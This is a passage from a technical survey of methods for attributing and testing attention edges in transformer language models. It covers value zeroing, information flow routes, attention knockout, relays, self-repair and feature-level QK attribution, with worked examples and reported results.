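The first two rows and the last use the same multiplication, so the differences among them come from the edge scores. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is less decisive because taking the length of its vectors discards their sign. ALTI also ranked tokens more consistently than gradient methods did across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network and the final classifier, so it cannot show which words favour one class over another.

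Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included the feed-forward network by running the whole layer again. Their method, value zeroing, sets the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every head and leaves all queries, keys and weights as they were. The score of the edge is the cosine distance, a measure of the angle, between the layer's original output at $i$ and its altered output:

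$$C_{ij} = 1-\cos\!\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}\big)$$

Keeping the weights fixed avoids a problem with attention sinks. In the example, deleting position 1 made the other weights grow and raised the head's output from 0.57 to 1.67. Zeroing position 1's value instead lowered the output only to 0.50, which correctly shows that the position supplied little content.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which a single word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the masked word must be "do" rather than "does" because of "pictures". Raw attention picked out such words less well than random scores, while value zeroing did best in every layer. They also used rollout to combine each method's scores across layers and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each input word. For BERT without further training, the rank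 correlations were all weak, at 0.26 for value zeroing, 0.19 for norms, 0.17 for ALTI and −0.10 for raw weights.

The method measures only what passes through the value vector, so it omits any effect that $j$ has as a key, such as drawing attention away from other positions. The cosine distance has no sign. If two positions supply the same information, zeroing either one may change little. The method also needs a separate run of each layer for every position.

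### Tracing the route to one prediction

Rollout produces one number per input token but doesn't show the path information took through the layers. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces that path backwards from the prediction. Its graph has a node for each position before and after every attention and feed-forward step. It scores edges with ALTI's closeness formula, but applies the formula to each head separately and also to the feed-forward steps and residual connections. Starting from the final vector at the last position, the algorithm keeps the incoming edges whose share of the sum exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, then repeats this at the nodes where those edges begin.

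On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the routes through GPT-2 small consisted mostly of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. They also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt, with or without a repeated name. These general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated search that replaces activations and reruns the model. It also works on any single text, without a matching contrast sentence. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both approaches, notes as a corresponding drawback that the routes tend to be larger and more generic.

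The threshold is local, which may explain some of this. An edge stays in the graph if it supplies enough of the next vector, even if the relevant part of that vector came from elsewhere. The method also treats attention weights as constants. An analysis that follows only values can show that the name movers in GPT-2 copied "Mary", but not that earlier heads had changed the name movers' queries.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, followed queries and keys too. Their method, UNPACK, relies on the fact that a feed-forward network has nearly the same form as attention:

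$$\text{attention: } \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j\, W_O v_j \qquad\qquad \text{feed-forward: } \sum_m \phi(k_m\cdot x_i)\,u_m$$

In the second sum, $m$ runs over the network's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed key $k_m$ and value $u_m$, and the function $\phi$ sets how strongly it responds. The vector $x_i$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so each score $k_m\cdot x_i$ splits exactly into one part per component. An attention score splits in the same way if either the query or the key stays fixed. UNPACK starts with the score of the predicted word and passes credit, positive or negative, back through these parts to the input tokens.

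On 100 prompts for GPT-2 small, the method ranked the correct name first among all input tokens 21% of the time when it followed only keys, and 97% when it followed queries, keys and values. When Chen and colleagues traced the score in favour of the repeated name, its first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second received 7.3%, close to the 8.7% that an unrelated name received in the same position in control sentences. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the second mention leads the model to suppress the name.

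UNPACK relies on choices that do not follow from the model. It gives queries, keys and values a third of the credit each, and splitting a score before softmax does not show how much the weight would change if one part were missing. Components in early layers also accumulate large totals simply because many paths pass through them. Chen and colleagues could recover the known connections between heads from queries alone or values alone, but this requires knowing which to use. They tested these credit scores only on this task, whose mechanism was already known.

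### Graphs over generated text

A language model that reasons in writing reads its own earlier sentences when it writes later ones, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer through an intermediate written step as well as through the model's layers. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) built a graph of these influences whose nodes are sentences in the prompt and output, rather than positions in different layers.

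Their framework, CAGE, can use any method that scores how much each earlier sentence affected a later one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to one. If $A$ holds these scores, the total influence over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because influence runs only forwards in the text. Suppose a model writes an intermediate sentence that depends 90% on the first sentence of the prompt and 10% on the second. Its answer then depends 80% on the intermediate sentence and 20% on the second prompt sentence. Counting only direct influence on the answer would give the first prompt sentence no credit. CAGE gives it $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, and gives the second $0.2+0.8\times0.1=0.28$.

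Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up only the direct influences of the prompt. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered five scoring methods, two models, two data sets and two versions of the test. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on a set of arithmetic problems with four models. The average improvements were 11% and 16%, but some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better.

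In a second test on the arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences and checked whether each relevant sentence still received roughly its fair share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. Its scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means that every relevant sentence received roughly its fair share, so the graph improved the explanations but left them incomplete.

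Because scores must add up to one, CAGE divides all the credit among earlier sentences even when the model writes a sentence mostly from facts it learned in training. CAGE also discards negative influences, as ALTI does, and Walker and Ewetz report that allowing them made the explanations less faithful. Other graphs over tokens start from features inside the model, which a later section explains. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such graphs and found longer and less concentrated paths behind correct answers than behind wrong ones.

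### What deletion tests measure

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from removing inputs and measuring how the output changes. One popular version of this test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then measures how well the model's prediction is preserved. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method that gives high scores to everything does better on this test because it keeps more words, whether or not it ranks them well.

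The effect was large enough to reverse the results. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores won, 0.132 to 0.089. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $n$ words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j^{\,\alpha}=\pi$$

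After the correction, every method did better than random scores on average over five data sets, but on one set of short reviews, most methods did so only when the test kept between about 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had misranked the top words or whether the model needed more context to do the task.

Huang and Chan also ran the reverse test, which removes high-scoring words and counts a larger change in the prediction as better. For Llama, raw attention and value zeroing averaged 0.768 and 0.766, slightly below random scores at 0.779, while their own gradient method averaged 0.919. One data set, BoolQ, largely determines this order, because its scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4 while scores on the other data sets are all below 0.82. Without BoolQ, raw attention and value zeroing both average 0.57, the gradient method 0.55 and random scores 0.50.

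The flaw that Huang and Chan corrected does not affect the main tests of ALTI and CAGE, which remove the same number of tokens or sentences for every method. But removing a word also changes the attention weights throughout the model, so the test measures how the model responds to a different input. Huang and Chan propose a second version of the test that holds the weights at their original values, which comes closer to measuring what content the edges carried. The two versions suit different questions, since a word can matter either for its content or for where it directs attention.

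Deletion tests can also favour methods that resemble them. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence of this bias, and two of the five scoring methods in CAGE's evaluation replace sentences with end-of-text tokens, as the test does. CAGE also wins with the other three, which suggests that the bias doesn't fully explain its results. But the test checks only the final scores of the prompt sentences. A graph could rank those sentences well and still have the wrong edges between intermediate steps.

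### Implicit attention in state-space models

Some sequence models have no attention weights to draw. A state-space model such as Mamba reads a sequence in order and keeps a state $h_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at every step. For a single channel, meaning one entry of the vector at each position, the update and the output are

$$h_t = F_t\,h_{t-1} + G_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

The matrix $F_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $G_t$ sets how the new input enters it, and $C_t$ reads the result. Mamba computes all three from the input at each step. Substituting the first equation into itself until only inputs remain gives

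$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} M_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad M_{ij}=C_i\,\big(F_i F_{i-1}\cdots F_{j+1}\big)\,G_j$$

The product in brackets is the identity when $j=i$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) read $M$ as an attention matrix in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. $C_i$ acts somewhat like a query and $G_j$ like a key, while the product between them measures how much of input $j$ remains at step $i$. For a time series, $M_{ij}$ shows how strongly a reading from step $j$ affects the output at step $i$.

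For instance, suppose the state is a single number, half of it carries over at each step, $G$ is 1, 2 and 1 at the three positions, and $C_3$ is 1. At position 3, the coefficients of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are then $0.5\times0.5\times1=0.25$, $0.5\times2=1$ and $1$.

Because these coefficients do not have to add up to one, the model has no surplus weight to place on a sink. They are negative if $C_i$ and $G_j$ have opposite signs, so they show direction, which softmax weights cannot. There are also far more of them to inspect, because every channel has its own matrix, and even the smallest published Mamba model has 1,536 channels per layer.

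The formula is exact for the recurrent step, but it treats $F$, $G$ and $C$, which depend on the input, as constants. As with information flow routes, an early input can therefore change how much of the state is kept without its coefficient reflecting that influence. The matrix also omits the short convolution before the recurrent step, which mixes neighbouring positions, and the gate after it, which can reduce the output.

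Ali and colleagues combined the matrices across layers with rollout and with a gradient-based method adapted from Chefer and colleagues. Edges in rollout are normally read as proportions, but these edges cannot be read that way directly because signed coefficients can cancel and their rows have no fixed total. Taking absolute values and rescaling the rows restores the proportions but removes the signs.

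## Testing edges by cutting them

Rollout and the methods that followed it estimate an edge's importance from an ordinary run of the model. A more direct test is to remove the edge, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this attention knockout. The result depends on how they remove the edge, which other paths remain and what they compare the change with.

### Ways to remove an edge

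The standard method changes a score before softmax. Once a head has calculated $s_{ij}$, the researcher replaces it with minus infinity, just as a causal mask does for later positions. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the edge gets no weight, and softmax divides the full weight among the remaining positions:

$$A'_{ij}=0,\qquad A'_{im}=\frac{A_{im}}{1-A_{ij}}\quad\text{for } m\neq j$$

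This is why removing position 1 from the three-position example raised the head's output from 0.57 to 1.67, although its edge contributed only 0.07.

Another option is to set the weight to zero after softmax and leave the other weights unchanged. This has the same effect on a head's output as value zeroing, so the output in the example falls by exactly the edge's contribution, to 0.50. Rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 afterward gives the same result as setting the edge's score to minus infinity before softmax. "Zeroing attention" in a paper could therefore mean zeroing with or without rescaling.

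Patching keeps the edge but replaces what it carries with activity recorded from another prompt. Suppose position 1 has a transformed value of 0.1 in the first prompt and 0.5 in a second. Patching the 0.5 into the first run changes the output to 0.85.

| Change to the edge 1 → 3 | Weights at position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Minus infinity before softmax | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 1.67 |
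| Zero after softmax | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Value from another prompt | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.85 |

These methods measure different things. Zeroing the edge while keeping the other weights fixed measures the content that the edge delivered. Setting its score to minus infinity shows what the head does when it cannot attend to that position, which includes moving the weight to other positions. For an attention sink, moving the weight can be nearly the whole effect. Patching measures only what differs between two prompts. If position 1 had the same value in both, patching would change nothing, even though the edge contributes 0.07.

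### Following a fact to the answer

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model has to combine the subject with the relation. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to find where this happens. The experiments used two models, a GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and about 1,200 such prompts for each that the model completed correctly.

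"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens by setting those attention scores to minus infinity in every head. It did this in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

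The knockout shows when the model needs these edges but not what information they carry. To find out, Geva and colleagues took the vector that each GPT-2 attention layer adds to the last position and used it to rank the words in the vocabulary. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one layer's top word was the model's eventual answer. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share fell to 30.2%, which suggests that attention often extracts the answer itself from the subject's position.

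They also traced how the answer got there. In GPT-2, the vector at the subject's last token encoded many words related to the subject. Removing the early feed-forward updates at that position cut the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. This part of the mechanism may not hold for all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall at this position than the feed-forward networks.

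### Relays

Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because information can slip past a cut in a single layer. The two-layer version of the example shows how. Rollout gave input 1 a share of 0.5725 at position 3. Without rescaling the other weights, cutting the edge 1 → 3 leaves these shares:

| Where the edge 1 → 3 is missing | Share of input 1 at position 3 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5725 |
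| First layer only | 0.38 |
| Second layer only | 0.2225 |
| Both layers | 0.03 |

The last 0.03 reaches position 3 through position 2. Position 2 attends to position 1 in the first layer, and position 3 attends to position 2 in the second. Setting the attention score from position 3 to position 1 to minus infinity raises the share that arrives by this indirect path from 0.03 to 0.10, because position 3 gives position 2 some of the weight it can no longer give position 1. A real model has many more positions and layers, so it has many more indirect paths.

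Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, saw the same problem in models that answer questions about videos. Blocking only a few layers let information bypass the cut, so they blocked nine at a time. When they stopped video frames from attending to earlier frames throughout the first half of the model, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell by 18–61%, depending on the task. In one example, the model then answered that a sphere moving to the right had moved to the left.

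Blocking every layer does not close the relays if the researcher cuts only the edges into the last position. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, made such cuts in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They used 250 pairs of an image and a yes-or-no question, and put the question either before or after the image. The table shows the change in accuracy, from 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the question last:

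| What the answer position cannot attend to | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| The image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| A random piece of text of the same size | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came last, hiding the image from the answer position made no difference, although the questions are about the image. The question's tokens had probably already attended to the image and passed the information on. Kim and colleagues found this route in their video models, with information moving from the video to the question and then to the last position.

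Abhinandan and colleagues describe a similar relay for the question, in which the punctuation and answer instructions after it can attend to it and carry its content to the answer position. They therefore interpret the 0.056 drop in accuracy as the effect of attending to the question directly, rather than the question's total influence. Accuracy was also not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

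Cutting edges from each end of a model in turn can help locate an effect. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to their trained input vector in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test returned to normal once the first several layers were blocked. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy recovered only once the cuts reached the early layers. Together, these results are stronger evidence than single-layer cuts that the vector's damage to accuracy began early.

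### Self-repair

A model can also make up for a cut by computing something different, which researchers call self-repair. Later heads calculate their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so their outputs may change when an earlier head's output is missing. Suppose one head adds 2 to the answer's score and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 2.5 when the earlier one is missing, the total falls only from 3 to 2.5, a quarter of what the missing head contributed.

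A relay delivers the blocked information by another path, whereas in self-repair the later head may use other information that was already available. The name movers in GPT-2 are an example of self-repair, and Wang and colleagues had to hold other heads' outputs fixed to see the name movers' direct contribution. A plain knockout cannot distinguish self-repair from a relay because it lets everything after the cut respond.

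Self-repair affects how to read Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*. They gave models questions such as who should speak about feng shui at a festival: a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. The score was

$$S=\log\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person})+P(\text{second person})}$$

The study compared $S$ for prompts that included the culturally related person with $S$ for prompts that replaced this person with an unrelated one. The size of the difference measures how strongly the association affects the choice. The study used 847 pairs of prompts and eight models, four of which were tuned to follow instructions.

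In each instruction-tuned model, Floro and Benedetto selected two or three heads whose attention distinguished the two kinds of prompt, and they tested the same heads in the version of the model without that tuning. They then blocked attention from the related person's tokens to the cultural item in those heads, which weakened the association's effect by 9–23%. They call this a lower bound, citing evidence from McGrath and colleagues (2023) that later layers partly compensate for missing components. But blocking attention also moves weight to other positions, which can add to the measured effect, so the true contribution could be smaller or larger than measured.

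They also varied the strength of the edges instead of only removing them. If $o$ is a head's ordinary output and $o_{\text{cut}}$ its output after the knockout, the adjusted output is

$$o_{\text{cut}}+\alpha\,(o-o_{\text{cut}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ knocks out the edge completely, and $\alpha=1$ leaves the run unchanged. In four models, the association's effect grew steadily as $\alpha$ rose to 3. In both versions of Llama, it dropped sharply at 3, so amplifying an edge does not always strengthen the behaviour that removing it weakens.

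### Choosing a fair control

Any cut disturbs a model somewhat, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Manvi and Tajreen compared the effect of cutting their chosen edges with that of cutting random ones. Starting at the last position, they selected the 15 incoming edges with the largest product of attention weight and value vector length, then repeated this for the positions where those edges began, for four steps in all. To cut the edges, they set their weights to zero and rescaled the rest.

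They used two tasks. One was to continue a repeated pattern, as in "The cat sat. The cat", where the next word should be "sat". The other was the task with Mary and John. The table shows the average drop in the score over 100 prompts per row. Its last column counts prompts where removing the chosen edges hurt no more than removing equally many random edges:

| Task and model | Chosen edges | Random edges | Prompts without the expected difference |
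|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, GPT-2 Small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Repetition, GPT-2 Medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Repetition, Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Names, GPT-2 Medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The differences are large, but the comparison is biased toward the chosen edges. Manvi and Tajreen selected edges partly for their large weights, so their cuts removed far more attention than the random cuts did. They acknowledge that this explains part of the gap and that they did not measure how much. A fairer control would remove random edges with the same total weight. The results show that one ordinary run is enough to find a set of edges the model needs on these tasks, but not how much better the method is than cutting any heavily weighted edges.

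In one control, Floro and Benedetto blocked the same kind of edge for the unrelated person, which strengthened the association's effect by 5–6% in the instruction-tuned models. In another, they repeated the original cut in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. None of these 400 trials weakened the effect as much as cutting the edges in the selected heads did.

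These controls show that both the edges and the heads matter. But the test is not fully independent, because Floro and Benedetto chose heads that distinguish two kinds of prompt and then measured the knockout on the same two kinds.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, went further by testing several kinds of edge in the same layers. They studied Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among several options, each with a name and a one-sentence description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. To see whether the model relied on names or descriptions, they moved every name to a different description and still counted the option with the correct description as the right answer.

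A fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of 320 questions. When Khan and colleagues stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, this fell to 16.2%. The table shows the results for the 160 questions whose sets of options they had not used to select components, along with accuracy on all 320 questions with the names in their usual places:

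| What the marker cannot attend to in layers 14–17 | Follows the misplaced name | Correct with usual names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Its option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Its option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The text | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| Other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| The question | 75.0% | 90.9% |

This design largely answers the objection about total attention. Averaged over heads, markers gave 27.4% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, but only about 12% to their own option's name in the layers where that share was highest. Cutting off the question still had no effect. Khan and colleagues also tested whether the names reached the markers through the descriptions, by blocking attention between names and descriptions in all 28 layers. The model still followed the misplaced names, which rules out that route.

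Patching gave consistent results. Khan and colleagues copied vectors from a run with the usual names into a run with misplaced ones, and measured how much of the correct option's lead this restored. On the option sets used for selection, copying the vectors at the names after layer 12 restored 93% of the lead, and copying them after layer 20 restored 17%. For the vectors at the markers, the figures were 4% and 97%. Most of the information from the names had therefore moved to the markers by layer 20.

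Patching the vectors at the descriptions restored almost nothing, even though blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions made the model follow the names more often. The descriptions had the same words in both runs, so patching changed little. Someone who used only patching could have concluded that the model ignored the descriptions.

Across 13 overlapping groups of four layers, attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of cutting those edges. Across the 448 individual heads, it had a correlation of only 0.01 with the effect of replacing the head's output with an average. The second test does not isolate the name edges, because it replaces everything a head writes, including content from other positions. But it does show that a head's strong attention to the names did not indicate that the model relied on that head to use them.

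### Raising weights instead of removing them

If attention to certain words helps a model, increasing it might improve the model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested this for articles, prepositions and punctuation, which may help a model retain information across a clause. It added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every such token before softmax, in all heads and layers:

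$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\delta$$

With $\delta=2$, average attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. The predictions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

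The study concludes that these tokens help through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. Its evidence is that inserting a comma at a clause boundary damaged predictions less than inserting a random content word, especially 40–80 tokens away. But the content words were inserted at random positions, so part of the comma's advantage may come from where it was placed. A new comma also creates new attention edges, so the experiment does not separate a token's content from the attention it gets.

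The failure to improve predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The study confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, although it tested predictions at much greater distances. The increase was surprisingly small, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. And raising the scores in every head could help some heads while disrupting others. Like Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights, the experiment shows only that a particular change to attention had little effect, so the model may still need the original edges.

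### Cutting sentences out of written reasoning

Models that reason in writing can produce thousands of tokens before an answer, too many to test each edge between them. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut whole sentences instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

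One test blocks all later tokens from attending to a given sentence, in every head and layer, while keeping the text the same. It then uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for each later token change. Averaging these changes over the tokens of a later sentence gives the strength of the edge between the two sentences.

In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then decided to check by converting the number to decimal, which gave 19. Much later, it explained that it had wrongly counted a leading zero in its first answer. Blocking the sentence where the model decided to check strongly affected the sentence where it noticed the conflict between 19 and 20, and the final explanation. The graph connects these three steps, which are dozens of sentences apart, as a chain of self-correction.

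Blocking every later token from attending to a sentence stops the tokens in between from passing on its information through their hidden vectors, but the written text can still carry it. If an intermediate sentence already states a result, the model can read it there without attending to the calculation that produced it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore interpret their measure as the direct effect of one sentence on another. This is only approximately correct, because the cut also changes the vectors of the sentences in between, and later sentences can still attend to those.

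They compared the graph with a second one that requires no changes inside the model. To build it, they had the model continue its solution 100 times from a given point, and compared continuations that kept the original sentence with ones where the model had written something different. This measures a sentence's total effect, including its indirect effects through later sentences. The two graphs had an average rank correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there are fewer sentences in between to carry indirect effects.

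The agreement is modest. Some of the gap is expected because the methods measure different effects and the continuations vary by chance. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking a model's attention to part of its own text creates conditions unlike its training, so some of the measured change may come from that mismatch. The comparison supports using the knockout graph to look for connections, but any single edge needs further checking.

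### What follows from a change, or from none

If blocking an edge by setting its attention score to minus infinity changes the output, then the output depends on that edge being available, at least for the inputs tested. The edge may not have carried useful content, though, because the change could come from the attention weight that moved to other edges. Zeroing the weight without rescaling the others can separate these two explanations. Showing that the edge matters more than others requires controls that remove a similar amount of attention in the same layers.

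If cutting an edge leaves the output the same, the edge may be unused, but a relay, self-repair or a second source of the same information could also explain the result. Khan and colleagues found that their model used both names and descriptions, and that either was usually enough. With the names in their usual places, blocking attention to them barely changed accuracy. When they deleted the descriptions, the same cut lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5% on their full set of 951 questions.

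An edge can even stay in use when the behaviour it supports has mostly disappeared. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with altered names, and it followed misplaced names only 11.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the descriptions in layers 14–17 raised that rate to 55.9%. The training had left the name edges working and made the descriptions count for more. So before concluding from an unchanged output that an edge is unused, a researcher needs to test inputs on which the possible sources lead to different outputs, and to block the likely relays too.

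A different test is to keep only the edges that seem important and remove the rest. Kim and colleagues kept the routes they had identified in a video model and blocked the other 58% of its attention edges, and the model answered questions about as well as before. The remaining 42% were therefore enough for those tasks, although other sets of edges might have worked too. That is still far too many edges for a person to read one by one, and a later section describes models trained to use fewer.

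## Explaining why an edge forms

Cutting an edge can show that a model's output depends on it, but not why the head gave it weight. The weight depends on a score computed from two residual-stream vectors, each holding many kinds of information. To explain the edge, researchers have to find which of that information produced the score.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues divided each head into two circuits. Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into the score gives

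$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The matrix $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. The edge from $j$ to $i$ adds $A_{ij}W_{OV}\,x_j$, so the reading position $i$ affects the size of this term but not its direction.

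The division between a head's QK and OV circuits can produce visible errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

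With two layers, a model can build an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a text reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The mechanism has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head reads "Aunt" from the position of "Sally" and writes there that the preceding token was "Aunt".
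2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "Sally" from a vector that now includes this information. The key matches the query at the second "Aunt", which looks for positions preceded by "Aunt".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" and raises its probability as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated several times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although the model could not have learned which of these tokens usually follow each other. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

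The edge from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" therefore depends on an edge in an earlier layer that changed a key. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition, an earlier head changes a later head's query. For example, heads in GPT-2 that read the second "John" change which tokens the name movers attend to. In V-composition, an earlier head changes what a later head copies. Rollout and similar methods trace only V-composition, because they take the attention weights as given.

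### What attribution graphs left out

In larger models, the vectors at each position represent more concepts than they have entries, so single entries are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used such features as the nodes of attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its output on one prompt. Its dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder, reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward networks. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

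An edge in these graphs joins two features, and its strength is

$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the target $t$. For these effects to add up exactly, they have to be linear, but attention is not linear because a feature can change the weights as well as what the heads copy. Ameisen and colleagues therefore recorded the attention weights for the prompt and treated them as constants. With the weights frozen, a target's input equals the sum of its incoming edges.

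The graphs predicted the effects of interventions fairly well. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But the researchers froze the attention weights, so the graphs could not explain them. For the Aunt Sally text, the graph for Haiku shows a direct edge from features on the token "Sally" to the output "Sally", but leaves out the match with "Aunt", which researchers had already explained in small models.

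The same problem appeared when Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The graph traced the output "B" to features on the tokens that follow the letter B in the question, but not to anything that distinguished 1945 from the other years. The researchers called their graphs "essentially useless" for the many prompts where the main step is choosing which tokens to attend to.

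### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step, which they call QK attribution. It starts by writing the vector at each position as a sum of features:

$$x_i=\sum_f a_f^{\,i}\,u_f+b+e_i$$

Here $a_f^{\,i}$ is the activity of feature $f$ at position $i$, $u_f$ is its direction, $b$ is a fixed bias and $e_i$ is the error, meaning whatever the features fail to capture. The score is bilinear: if either vector stays fixed, the score is linear in the other. Multiplying out the two sums therefore gives one term for every pair of components, shown here without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$:

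$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_f\sum_g a_f^{\,i}\,a_g^{\,j}\;u_f^\top W_{QK}\,u_g\;+\;\text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the double sum multiplies the activities of a query-side feature and a key-side feature by the strength with which the head matches them. The terms add up exactly to the score. In the three-position example, position 3 had a score of 1.95 against position 1. If that were an induction edge, the attribution might look like this:

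| Query side | Key side | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| The current token is "Aunt" | The previous token was "Aunt" | 1.50 |
| Bias | This token is a name | 0.60 |
| All other pairs | | −0.15 |

If each position has a hundred active features, one score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs, so researchers look at the largest terms. The formula also needs adjusting for many current models. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, makes the matrix between query and key depend on the distance between the two positions. Normalisation before the head has to be approximated as linear.

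A model has many heads, so Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which ones carried a given edge of the attribution graph. They computed a head loading for each head $h$:

$$\text{loading}_h=a_s\,a_t\,\big(u_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\,u_s\big)\,A^h_{ts}$$

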